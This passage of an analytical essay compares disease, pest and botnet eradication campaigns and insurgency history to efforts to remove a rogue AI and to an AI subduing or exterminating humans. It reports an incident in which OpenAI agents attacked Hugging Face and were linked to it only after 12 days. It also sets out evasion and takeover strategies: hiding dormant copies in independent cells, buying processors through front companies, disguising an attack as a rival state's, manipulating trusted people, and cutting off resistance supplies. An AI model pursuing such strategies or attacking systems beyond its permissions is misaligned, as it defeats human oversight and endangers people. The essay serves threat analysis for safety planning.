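The Nigerian boycott may, however, have been easier to end than opposition built up by a rogue AI. The boycotters had no interest in keeping polio. They wanted their children to be safe, and vaccination could resume once people they trusted had checked the vaccine. A safety test would not satisfy someone whose business depends on a rogue AI, though compensation or a replacement service might. Other opponents, such as lawful owners of the same open-weight model, would have good reasons that did not come from manipulation. A campaign that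 dismissed all its critics as the AI's dupes would repeat the mistake of the officials who underestimated Kano's leaders.

The malaria programme could publish its schedule years ahead because mosquitoes couldn't use it to evade the programme. People planning a campaign against an AI that can read would want to keep their methods and timing secret. But northern Nigeria's leaders refused to accept tests of the polio vaccine in which they had no part, and people asked to give up their computers without an explanation would probably refuse too. The planners might let a few widely trusted people examine the plans in advance, but the AI could then learn the plans from any of them.

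## What removing malicious software shows about removing rogue AI

Removing malicious software is a closer precedent for a campaign against rogue AI than eradicating smallpox or rats, because the target is software running on other people's computers. Security teams have also faced opponents who studied their methods. In early 2009, while companies and researchers were blocking a worm called Conficker, its unknown author released a new version designed to overwhelm the blocking. Unlike rogue AI, however, malicious software relied on people to do the planning, and police could sometimes arrest them.

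Many malicious programs link the machines they infect into a botnet, a network that takes orders from a remote operator. Defenders have often cut the operator off from the network, but they have rarely removed the program from every infected machine.

### Six years of cleaning up Conficker

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that Conficker would use. The worm appeared four weeks later. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version of the worm was also spreading through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

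Every day, each computer infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 internet domain names and checked them for new orders. The defenders had to block all 250, because the malware's author needed to register only one to send orders. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics worked together to block the names. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries. It mostly succeeded, although nearly a million machines had already received the new version.

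The group's members said their biggest success was keeping the author out and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Some doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic. On Dowdle's scale, they had achieved control.

The group had redirected many of the domains to servers that recorded every infected machine still contacting them for instructions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to track the clean-up in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm after six years, although its author had abandoned it long before. At 37 per cent a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

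That rate is about 0.13 per cent a day. To stop an AI population that doubles every three days from growing, defenders would have to remove 21 per cent of it a day, about 160 times that rate. The comparison somewhat understates how fast defenders could work, because the 37 per cent is net of any new infections, and few people hurry to remove a worm that no longer does anything.

Australia, Germany, Japan and a few other countries had national programmes that helped internet providers warn customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster in those countries. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it looked harmless, but the machines it infected were open to other attacks. Conficker's records contained 15 per cent of the internet addresses recorded for GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet. The overlap was 6 per cent when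 the researchers compared the records day by day.

Conficker even seemed to disappear more slowly than owners replaced computers running Windows XP. The remaining copies were apparently on machines that nobody maintained, much as polio persists where health workers can't easily go. According to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*, the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017. That seems to be a total for the year, so it doesn't mean more machines were infected at once than in 2014.

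### Removal by remote command

In two later campaigns, the authorities acted without waiting for owners. The first was against Emotet, which criminals used to break into computers and install other malicious programs. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust announced in *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* that authorities from eight countries had taken control of the servers behind it. The FBI had identified about 1.6 million computers that Emotet infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

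The police then used Emotet's servers to send infected machines a replacement file. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the file was set to uninstall the program at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. That one command removed Emotet in an afternoon, while years of warnings had failed to remove Conficker. But some of the people who knew how to run Emotet were still free, and in November 2021 its operators began rebuilding it through machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled.

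PlugX is a spying tool, and one version of it copied itself through USB sticks. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that PlugX's operators had abandoned but infected machines still contacted. From July 2024 French police and Sekoia used the address to send those machines PlugX's own command to delete itself. The US Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI, with court warrants, had removed PlugX from 4,258 computers in the United States in the same way. The command could reach only machines that were online, so a copy on an unplugged USB stick would have survived, as a stored copy of an AI model would.

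Both operations worked because the programs carried out commands from whoever controlled their servers. A rogue AI might not accept commands this way. People can sometimes hijack today's AI agents by planting text for them to read, so a removal campaign might use this method instead, but it can't be relied on to make an agent delete itself and all its copies.

Botnet operators have also learned to keep several ways to send commands. The Glassworm botnet, which targeted software developers, could receive commands through a blockchain, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events and ordinary servers. TechRadar quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying it had to disrupt all four at once, because the operators could have rebuilt quickly using any one that still worked.

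### Botnets that nobody needs to run

In some botnets, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so there are no central servers to seize. The Sality botnet had worked this way for years before CrowdStrike and authorities from several countries disrupted it on 31 August 2026. CircleID reports that Sality, which dates from 2003, had up to a million machines at its peak. By the time of the operation, its operator could reach just over 15,000, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*. The operation cut those machines off from the operator but did not clean them. The Conficker campaign stalled at the cleanup stage, which the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, is now working on for Sality by helping internet providers find and clean the infected machines, according to its *Media Coverage*.

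Mozi, a botnet of home routers, cameras and video recorders, is a more worrying precedent because it has survived without an operator. Each infected device carries the program and spreads it to others. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the devices an update that shut the program down, and many people thought Mozi was gone. In 2025 *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, close to other researchers' counts in 2019 and 2022. Over months of observation, no new version of the program appeared and nobody issued new instructions.

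Mozi's population held steady although individual infections were often short. Half lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was about 49 hours. If those lifetimes are typical, Mozi needs roughly 6,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. It spreads by old methods, the newest of which exploits a flaw published in 2022.

New devices also keep getting infected. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old, insecure devices. A campaign that patched every existing router would still have to stop people from plugging in vulnerable ones.

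Mozi cannot plan, and an AI that could find new software flaws would have more ways to replace lost copies. But Mozi can run on almost any cheap router, whereas a capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power. Mozi's persistence is good evidence that a self-copying population can persist without its operator, but weaker evidence about how large a rogue AI population could become.

### Patches, quarantine and the best-connected machines

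Most of the tools in these campaigns have rough counterparts in public health and pest control.

| Measure against software | Biological counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | Vaccination | The target can block it: Conficker switched off Windows updates |
| Remote deletion | Mass drug treatment | One command can reach every connected machine, if the program obeys |
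| Disconnection | Quarantine | An isolated copy can wait indefinitely |
| Blocking the operator's domains | None | Pathogens have no operator |
| Releasing a rival program | Introducing a natural enemy | The rival might plan as well |

Quarantine worked against smallpox partly because each patient died or recovered within weeks, after which the virus in that patient was gone. Disconnecting an infected computer leaves the malware on it intact, so it gives a campaign time to clean machines but does little to reduce the number that need cleaning.

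How well vaccination works depends on who receives it. Simple epidemic models assume that everyone has about the same number of contacts, and in those models an infection that spreads too weakly dies out. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that even a weakly spreading infection can persist on a very uneven network, where a few members have enormous numbers of links.

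In the model, a clean machine can catch the infection from any infected neighbour, and a machine that recovers can catch it again. Let λ be the rate at which the infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which infected machines recover. If every machine has k links, each infected machine infects about λk others before it recovers, so the infection persists in the network only if λ is greater than 1/k.

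On an uneven network, an infection that follows links tends to arrive at well-connected machines, simply because more links lead to them. The average machine it reaches has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. The infection therefore persists if

λ > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls towards zero. Even a weak infection can then survive, though it may be on only a small share of machines at any time. They offered this to explain why some computer viruses lingered for years at low levels.

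To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a network has 10,000 machines, of which 9,900 have 4 links each and 100 have 400 each. The average is about 8 links per machine.

| Network | Value of λ above which the infection persists |
|---|---|
| Every machine has about 8 links | 0.13 |
| The uneven network | 0.005 |
| The uneven network with 100 random machines protected | 0.005 |
| The uneven network with the 100 best-connected machines protected | 0.40 |

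Protecting the best-connected 1 per cent of machines raises the threshold about 80-fold, because it also removes about half the links of the remaining machines. A campaign that protected machines at random would have to cover nearly 99 per cent of them to get the same result.

This approach works best when an infection has to follow existing links, such as shared folders or saved passwords. Conficker and Mozi also probed internet addresses directly, so they could reach an exposed machine that had no such link to an infected one. Mohammed and colleagues did find 83 well-connected, long-lived nodes in Mozi, 0.02 per cent of the network, that appeared in the contact lists of 71 per cent of the others. Removing these nodes might break up the botnet's communications, but infected routers could go on probing for new victims.

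Asghari and colleagues tried epidemic models on a worm and gave them up, even though the worm did not plan. The standard models assume constant rates of infection and recovery, which is implausible over six years. The simplest one also rules out reinfection, which was a serious problem for some companies. For some countries, quite different parameter values fitted the data equally well.

The most useful machines to protect from rogue AI may be those with processors that can run it, however many network connections they have, because copies on other machines may depend on them, as the Toronto worm's copies did. Cloud companies own a large share of these processors and can patch, monitor or disconnect thousands of machines at a time, a degree of control that no health service has over people.

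### RAND's three options for a worldwide emergency

None of these clean-ups involved a program that threatened civilisation. Vermeer considers that case and assumes that the United States must act quickly and without first negotiating with other countries. His study therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be an important part of any wider response.

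A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that, at its strongest, would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to ruin small components. But each detonation covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at close to full strength, so covering the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 detonations. They would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold. Nobody can learn how well the pulse works in practice without setting one off.

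Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Even if they did not, the damage might weaken people's response more than it weakened the AI.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to attempt one.

| Method | What it requires | What would probably still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes that guide traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
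| Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Connections by numerical address, and most name lookups for about a day |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private links and networks within countries |

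Attacking the domain name system looks easiest, since the other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, but a capable AI could get around this by keeping a list of numerical addresses, because domain names exist only for human convenience. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would get through. All three methods would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

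The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to change themselves quickly enough to keep up with the rogue AI. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch first. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead break into infected machines and delete the rogue system.

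The main advantage of an AI built to hunt a rogue AI is that it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. But giving the hunter enough independence to win might mean giving up control of it. Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though highly speculative. Self-copying programs released to compete with a rogue AI might become pests themselves, as stoats did in New Zealand. Settlers released them in the 1880s to control rabbits, and conservation workers are now trying to eradicate them.

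Nothing one country could do alone looks reliable, so Vermeer recommends planning with other countries in advance so that they can act locally and together. The Conficker group coordinated in this way within a few weeks, but it was asking registries to block domain names, a much smaller request than shutting down data centres.

### Who is attacking, and how much a response may cost

A government would first have to work out that it was dealing with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible and had spread as far as in the scenario, an effective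 response might be nearly impossible.

People fighting malaria did not have to work out who was behind it, but people responding to an attack by a rogue AI may have to identify the attacker. OpenAI took 12 days to link its own agents to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though those agents were not trying to blame anyone else. A rogue AI that planned ahead could gain much more time by making its attack look like a rival state's, and the resulting dispute might prevent the cooperation needed to remove the AI.

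Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. The mildest measures against an AI that resists are closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI against it. The next level includes splitting or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. At the highest level, governments would shut down electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. For accidents, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. Governments could set these up now with little political difficulty.

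A contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so a shutdown might have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to secure food, medicine and backup power to help people live through it, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

Estimates of the damage from ordinary worms give a rough idea of when extreme measures would be worth their cost. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental off switch, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions could have cost around $100 billion.

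They also asked security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare, powerful attack code that such worms need. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the questions were about people who use AI to build worms. A rogue AI could have other aims and might do far less or far more damage.

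The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. If a global internet shutdown cut that by a tenth, it would cost about $30 billion a day, three times the estimated damage from NotPetya. Governments would be foolish to pay that for long to remove an AI that was doing as much harm as a bad worm. They would probably settle for controlling it instead.

Halstead and Righetti's respondents also considered giving defenders a four-month head start with a new model before anyone could download it. The median respondent expected this to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was enough. Past clean-ups support that doubt. Nearly a third of Windows machines still lacked the Conficker patch more than two months after its release, and Mozi still exploits flaws that are several years old.

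### Could a concerted effort finish the job?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a determined worldwide effort could shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability. Those who doubt it point out that many suitable processors are already privately owned and that people can often rent more with few identity checks. An AI with money could pay people to buy processors in shops or set up front companies. It could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Strict rules in most countries would not be enough if a few stayed lax. Police have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or criminal hacker networks completely, even with great effort.

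The opposing argument is that a rogue AI becomes easier to find as it does more. It may be hard to stop it from committing crimes online, but it should be easier to keep it from spending the proceeds on large amounts of computing power. Legitimate companies would have far more processors, and as newer and better ones came out under tighter controls, the rogue AI would fall further behind.

The doubters accept much of this. They don't expect rogue AI to obtain even a twentieth of the world's AI processors, and they agree that it would probably weaken over time, but they argue that some of it would survive. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the campaign would eradicate rogue AI or only control it. A small surviving population might be tolerable if it could do little harm.

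Cutting a rogue AI off from the chip supply helps eradication mainly by preventing it from replacing lost cells. Suppose an AI runs in 200 cells and investigators find 5 per cent of them each month, which is slightly faster than Conficker's median decline. If the AI can't set up new cells, it will take nearly nine years to get down to the last one. If one cell in twenty also sets up another each month, the number will hardly fall. Tight control of processors could therefore bring an otherwise permanent campaign to an end, provided investigators keep finding 5 per cent a month when only a few cells are left.

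That advantage would shrink if rogue AI could run well on household devices. The model that Anthropic's researchers split across 15 television boxes ran only very slowly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, four botnets that it helped disrupt in March 2026 had captured more than three million devices, enough for 200,000 copies at 15 devices each. Most were devices like video recorders, cameras and routers, which are probably too weak to run even a fifteenth of such a model. But controls on the sale of advanced processors would not have kept these devices out of a botnet, because their owners had already bought them.

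## Humans as a target that breeds slowly and learns quickly

An AI campaigning against humans would face more than eight billion people. They take decades to replace their losses, far longer than rats or software, but they can hear of a threat within hours and start organising against it. How much each trait matters depends on what the AI is trying to remove.

### Removing people and removing organised resistance

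An AI might aim to remove people themselves, or only their organised resistance. Eradication describes only the first aim, because organised resistance consists of ties among people, such as trust and a willingness to risk carrying messages, rather than a population that breeds. A ruler can break those ties without killing anyone, by jailing a movement's leaders or giving them what they want, but the same people can form new ties years later over a new grievance. The whole population is therefore a reservoir for resistance, and as long as people live and talk to one another, a ruler can control resistance but not eradicate it.

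Resistance can also grow much faster than a population. A movement of 1,000 people in which every member recruits one new person each year would have about a million members after ten years. Even the fastest-growing human population would increase by less than half in that time. No movement could keep up that pace for long, since it would run out of willing recruits. Even so, birth rates are a poor guide to how soon a crushed movement might recover.

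### How fast people can multiply

The fastest sustained human population growth on record is probably that of the Hutterites, a Christian group who farm in communal colonies in Canada and the northern United States. Hutterites fled Russia in the 1870s for what is now South Dakota, where 443 of them chose to live communally. By 1990 there were 31,521 Hutterites. At their fastest they grew by about 4 per cent a year, which doubles a population in 17 to 18 years. Time reported in the 1950s that the Population Reference Bureau thought they might be the world's most prolific people, with a birth rate almost double that of the United States.

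The Hutterites opposed birth control, and married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had around 10 children on average, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* treats families of that size as the theoretical maximum for the species. A woman has only a 20 to 30 per cent chance of conceiving in a menstrual cycle, and each child needs many years of care.

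Even among the Hutterites, births had fallen to 4.8 per woman by 1990, as people married later and more of them left, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. The article reports that there were 58,392 Hutterites in 2024. The rates for the two foraging peoples below come from *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*.

| Population | Growth a year | Doubling time | Yearly removal that would hold numbers level |
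|---|---|---|---|
| Hutterites at their fastest | 4% | 17–18 years | 3.8% |
| Amish, recent decades | 3.5% | 20 years | 3.4% |
| Hutterites, 1990–2024 | 1.8% | 38 years | 1.8% |
| Hadza, foragers in Tanzania | 1.4% | 50 years | 1.4% |
| !Kung, foragers in southern Africa | 0.2% | About 400 years | 0.2% |

The highest of these removal rates is about 0.01 per cent a day, whereas software that doubles every three days requires 21 per cent a day. Judged by breeding rate alone, people look like the animals that campaigns remove most easily. But mink in Britain survived despite breeding slowly, because they travelled too far for the campaign to contain them, and people travel farther than mink.

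Most foraging peoples today grow by more than 1 per cent a year, which no population can keep up indefinitely. The anthropologists Gurven and Davison propose that humans evolved as a colonising species, spreading into new areas in good times and crashing fairly often. If so, people have a long history of recovering from local disasters, though presumably in part because newcomers could move in from elsewhere. A worldwide campaign would leave no unaffected area to supply those newcomers.

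### Knowledge that no single person holds

Mosquitoes needed several generations to evolve resistance to DDT. The same number of human generations would take a century or more, but most human adaptation doesn't depend on genes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that humans owe their success to learning from one another so well that improvements accumulate across generations. Descendants of tropical foragers had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and survived there mainly through clothes, shelters and hunting methods that no individual could have invented alone. *The cultural evolution of technology* argues that culture produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution changes bodies.

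Boyd and colleagues describe how Inuit hunters in West Greenland adapted their kayaks for shooting. When firearms first arrived, the hunters could not use them from a kayak, because the boat veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Some younger hunters copied the plate anyway, made it badly, and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position it kept the kayak steady enough for shooting, and over the next 50 years other hunters refined it into a keel.

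Nobody planned that keel, and an AI that could out-think any individual hunter might not have foreseen it either. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* makes the general point that many people of ordinary intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can produce adaptations that no single genius could. The difficulty for a human target is that this takes time. Fifty years is quick for a species that doubles every few decades, but very slow compared with software that can send its copies an exact record of what it has learned. People can move faster when they recognise a common threat. In under three weeks, the group fighting Conficker arranged with more than 100 countries to block domain names.

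Humans' dependence on shared knowledge is also a weakness. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the North West Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in northern Canada, and every man died, of starvation and scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

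A group can also lose such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but did not know how to make them. The population fell for about 40 years, until visitors from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and then it grew again. This looks like the effect of a population threshold, although a single case can't establish that one existed.

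Other researchers, among them John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, put more weight on individual intelligence, which they think lets people work out cause and effect and improvise solutions wherever they are. If they are right, a few isolated survivors might invent what they need to survive, whereas Boyd and colleagues' view implies that isolating people from one another could hurt them almost as much as reducing their numbers. Franklin's expedition is good evidence for Boyd's view, since his men failed to improvise a way to survive despite having two years and strong reason to try.

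Another drawback of learning by copying is that it spreads false beliefs, especially when they are already common or come from prestigious people. In experiments, children who watched an adult open a puzzle box copied every step, including the pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skipped those. Boyd and colleagues think trusting others in this way usually helps, because many useful practices work for reasons that their users don't understand. But in northern Nigeria, rumours about polio vaccine were convincing largely because respected leaders backed them. An AI that was good at persuasion could use the same trust to turn people against one another, or to convince them that they had nothing to resist.

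### What people depend on

Most people now are much less self-sufficient than the Inuit were. They buy food that strangers grow and transport, and they rely on electricity for water, heating and medical care. If those systems failed for long, a large city would be somewhat like Franklin's crew, with many intelligent people who did not know how to live where they were. Communications matter almost as much, because people who cannot reach one another cannot organise or pass on what they have learned. An AI could also watch people through the networks they use to communicate.

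Skilled people are also slow to replace. Raising a child and training them as an engineer takes more than 20 years, while a copy of an AI model has all the original's skills as soon as it runs. A resistance that lost its few hundred best engineers could not raise and train replacements during a campaign of ordinary length, although it could retrain people with related skills in less time.

At present, however, AI depends on people at least as heavily. People build its processors, run the power stations and repair the data centres.

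### RAND's report on extinction

Vermeer and two RAND colleagues examined the first aim in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he described in Scientific American. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. The team doubted that such numbers helped policymakers much, so it asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried, not whether it would try. It looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

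The team concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause but could not be ruled out. This conclusion counts against its starting hypothesis, although much of the difficulty does come from people being so numerous and widely spread. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

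That revival would take centuries. If 800,000 survivors multiplied as fast as the Hutterites once did, they would need about 235 years to reach eight billion, and 5,000 survivors would need about 365. At 1 per cent a year, which is closer to the rate among foragers, they would need about 925 and 1,435 years. Slow breeding would therefore help an AI more after a failed attempt than before one, because it could try again long before the population recovered. The campaigners on Gough Island did not have that much time, because the few surviving mice bred quickly.

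According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people, because causing extinction would require further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer's team judged that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

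Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face, which came after the Safety Report, is some evidence of progress in gaining access to real-world systems, but OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

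In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory also argues that past genocides prove a power that controls a population can kill it without advanced technology. The comparison is only partly convincing, because no perpetrator of genocide has ruled the whole world, and many survivors escaped beyond the perpetrators' reach. An AI without worldwide control would face the same problem as the campaigns that cleared a disease from one country while it persisted next door.

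An AI that only wanted to rule humans would not need the last capability on Vermeer's list, since it could leave people alive to maintain the machines it depended on. It might therefore be able to subdue humans well before it could survive without them.

### When insurgents lose

Evidence about the second aim comes from governments that tried to put down rebellions. In RAND's *Paths to Victory*, Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013) compared 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010, using nearly 300 factors to test 24 ideas about what works. They left 12 cases out of the main comparison, one because the outcome was unclear and the others because they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the result. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59.

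| Situation | Cases | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| The government used escalating repression and collective punishment | 33 | 10 |
| It concentrated on destroying the insurgents | 44 | 32% |
| It gave equal or greater attention to the reasons for the revolt | 15 | 73% |
| It cut the insurgents' supplies, but they remained popular | 14 | 12 |
| Most people backed the government, but it did not cut the insurgents' supplies | 3 | 0 |
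| The government or its forces lacked commitment | 17 | 0 |

The rows overlap, and the two percentages are slightly inconsistent with the total. If governments won 28 cases in all, including 11 of the 15 in the third row, they must have won 17 of the 44 in the second, or 39 per cent. The contrast between the two approaches is large either way.

The table may make repression look worse than it is, because a government that is already losing might turn to it in desperation. But repression does not seem to be merely a symptom of losing. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) reports on an earlier study of 30 insurgencies, in which repression often gave governments the upper hand for a time, but they later lost in most of those cases. An AI that measured its progress by how quiet people had become could also mistake a temporary advantage for lasting control.

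The finding about supplies is more worrying for a human resistance. Paul and colleagues define supplies, or "tangible support", as recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and safe places to retreat to, whether from the local population or from abroad. Every winning government substantially reduced them, and only two governments that did so lost. An AI that controlled payments, transport and communications might be able to cut off rebels' supplies without becoming popular. If the AI ruled everywhere, no foreign country could offer rebels weapons or refuge.

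Every winning government was also committed to winning and able to adapt when the insurgents changed their methods. No losing government had both of these strengths and also reduced the insurgents' supplies. Software could presumably adapt quickly, and it would not tire. The winners also needed forces strong enough to make the insurgents fight as guerrillas instead of as a regular army, and the quality of those forces mattered more than their size.

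The median government victory over insurgents took 11 years, and the median defeat about eight. Once a government's good practices outweighed its bad ones, it typically needed almost six more years to win. In the wars that governments went on to win, insurgents had the upper hand at the end of 32 of the 58 earlier phases, so a resistance that was ahead after a few years could still lose.

Paul and colleagues also scored each of the 59 cases by counting how many of 15 good practices it showed and subtracting how many of 11 bad ones. Every loser scored minus 1 or below, and every winner scored 2 or above. This perfect separation deserves some suspicion because the researchers knew how each war had ended, and a few of the practices, such as having most local people on the government's side, may be consequences of winning as much as causes.

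Two features of the sample make its results hard to apply to AI. It includes only revolts that grew large enough to count as insurgencies, so it leaves out rulers who prevented people from organising at all, which probably makes rulers look weaker than they are. Excluding 12 cases may have the opposite effect. Most were revolts against colonial or white-minority rule, arguably the nearest human parallel to rule by an AI, and governments won only one of them. However, colonial powers could go home when a war no longer seemed worth fighting, and an AI might have nowhere else to go.

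### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The governments in RAND's study already held power when the revolts began, whereas an AI would first have to gain it. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticises the assumption that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined, which he considers a simplistic model of military takeovers. He bases his case on three conquests of the early sixteenth century.

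Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico after landing with about one soldier for every thousand the Aztec capital could muster. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. The invaders had better weapons and ships, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken Mexico. He thinks strategy and diplomacy made the difference, and that the invaders had learned both from experience. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports along the African coast. If so, an AI might be able to subdue humans with only somewhat better technology and a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy.

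Critics replied that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease gave Afonso no help, and that an empire that lost nine-tenths of its people would still have about a tenth of its strength, far more than the invaders had. One critic thought this badly underestimated the damage, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it nearly all its ability to act. The history of the Polar Inuit partly supports the critic, because when a knowledgeable minority died, the group lost skills that the survivors needed. For a time Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might require chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading several histories, and he said in his talk that his overall opinion had not changed.

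Local allies made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army, so the campaign was partly a war among the peoples of Mexico, from which a few hundred Spaniards gained the most. This weakens the claim that a tiny force beat an empire, but it doesn't make the precedent any more comforting. The ability to form alliances helps people resist a common enemy, and it also lets an outsider join one group against another. An AI might likewise win by advising one side and end up as the real ruler.

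People who survive the first encounter can learn from it. Later Inca forces were much smaller but did better in open battle against the Spanish once they were used to horses. Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons in the 1850s and modernised quickly enough to keep its independence. Both cases suggest that a human target would benefit greatly from early warning and from time to study the AI's methods. The three conquests also came from one part of Europe within a few decades, so they are not independent tests of how often small forces succeed.

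Conquerors seldom had to find or defeat every person, because they needed to control only the few whom the others obeyed. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, whose subjects were used to obeying orders from the top. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey in Bengal after persuading Mir Jafar, an enemy commander, to switch sides. The Company later obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes on behalf of the Mughal emperor, and so took over a working system of government. Most people went on dealing with familiar officials.

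But rulers who depend on local partners also depend on how hard those partners are willing to fight. In *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013), Paul reports that governments backed by foreign troops or advisers won 14 of 28 wars, about the same rate as governments fighting alone. None won when the local government lacked commitment, however capable its foreign backers were. An AI that ruled through people would have the same problem until it had enough machines to replace them.

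## Which campaign the eradication record favours

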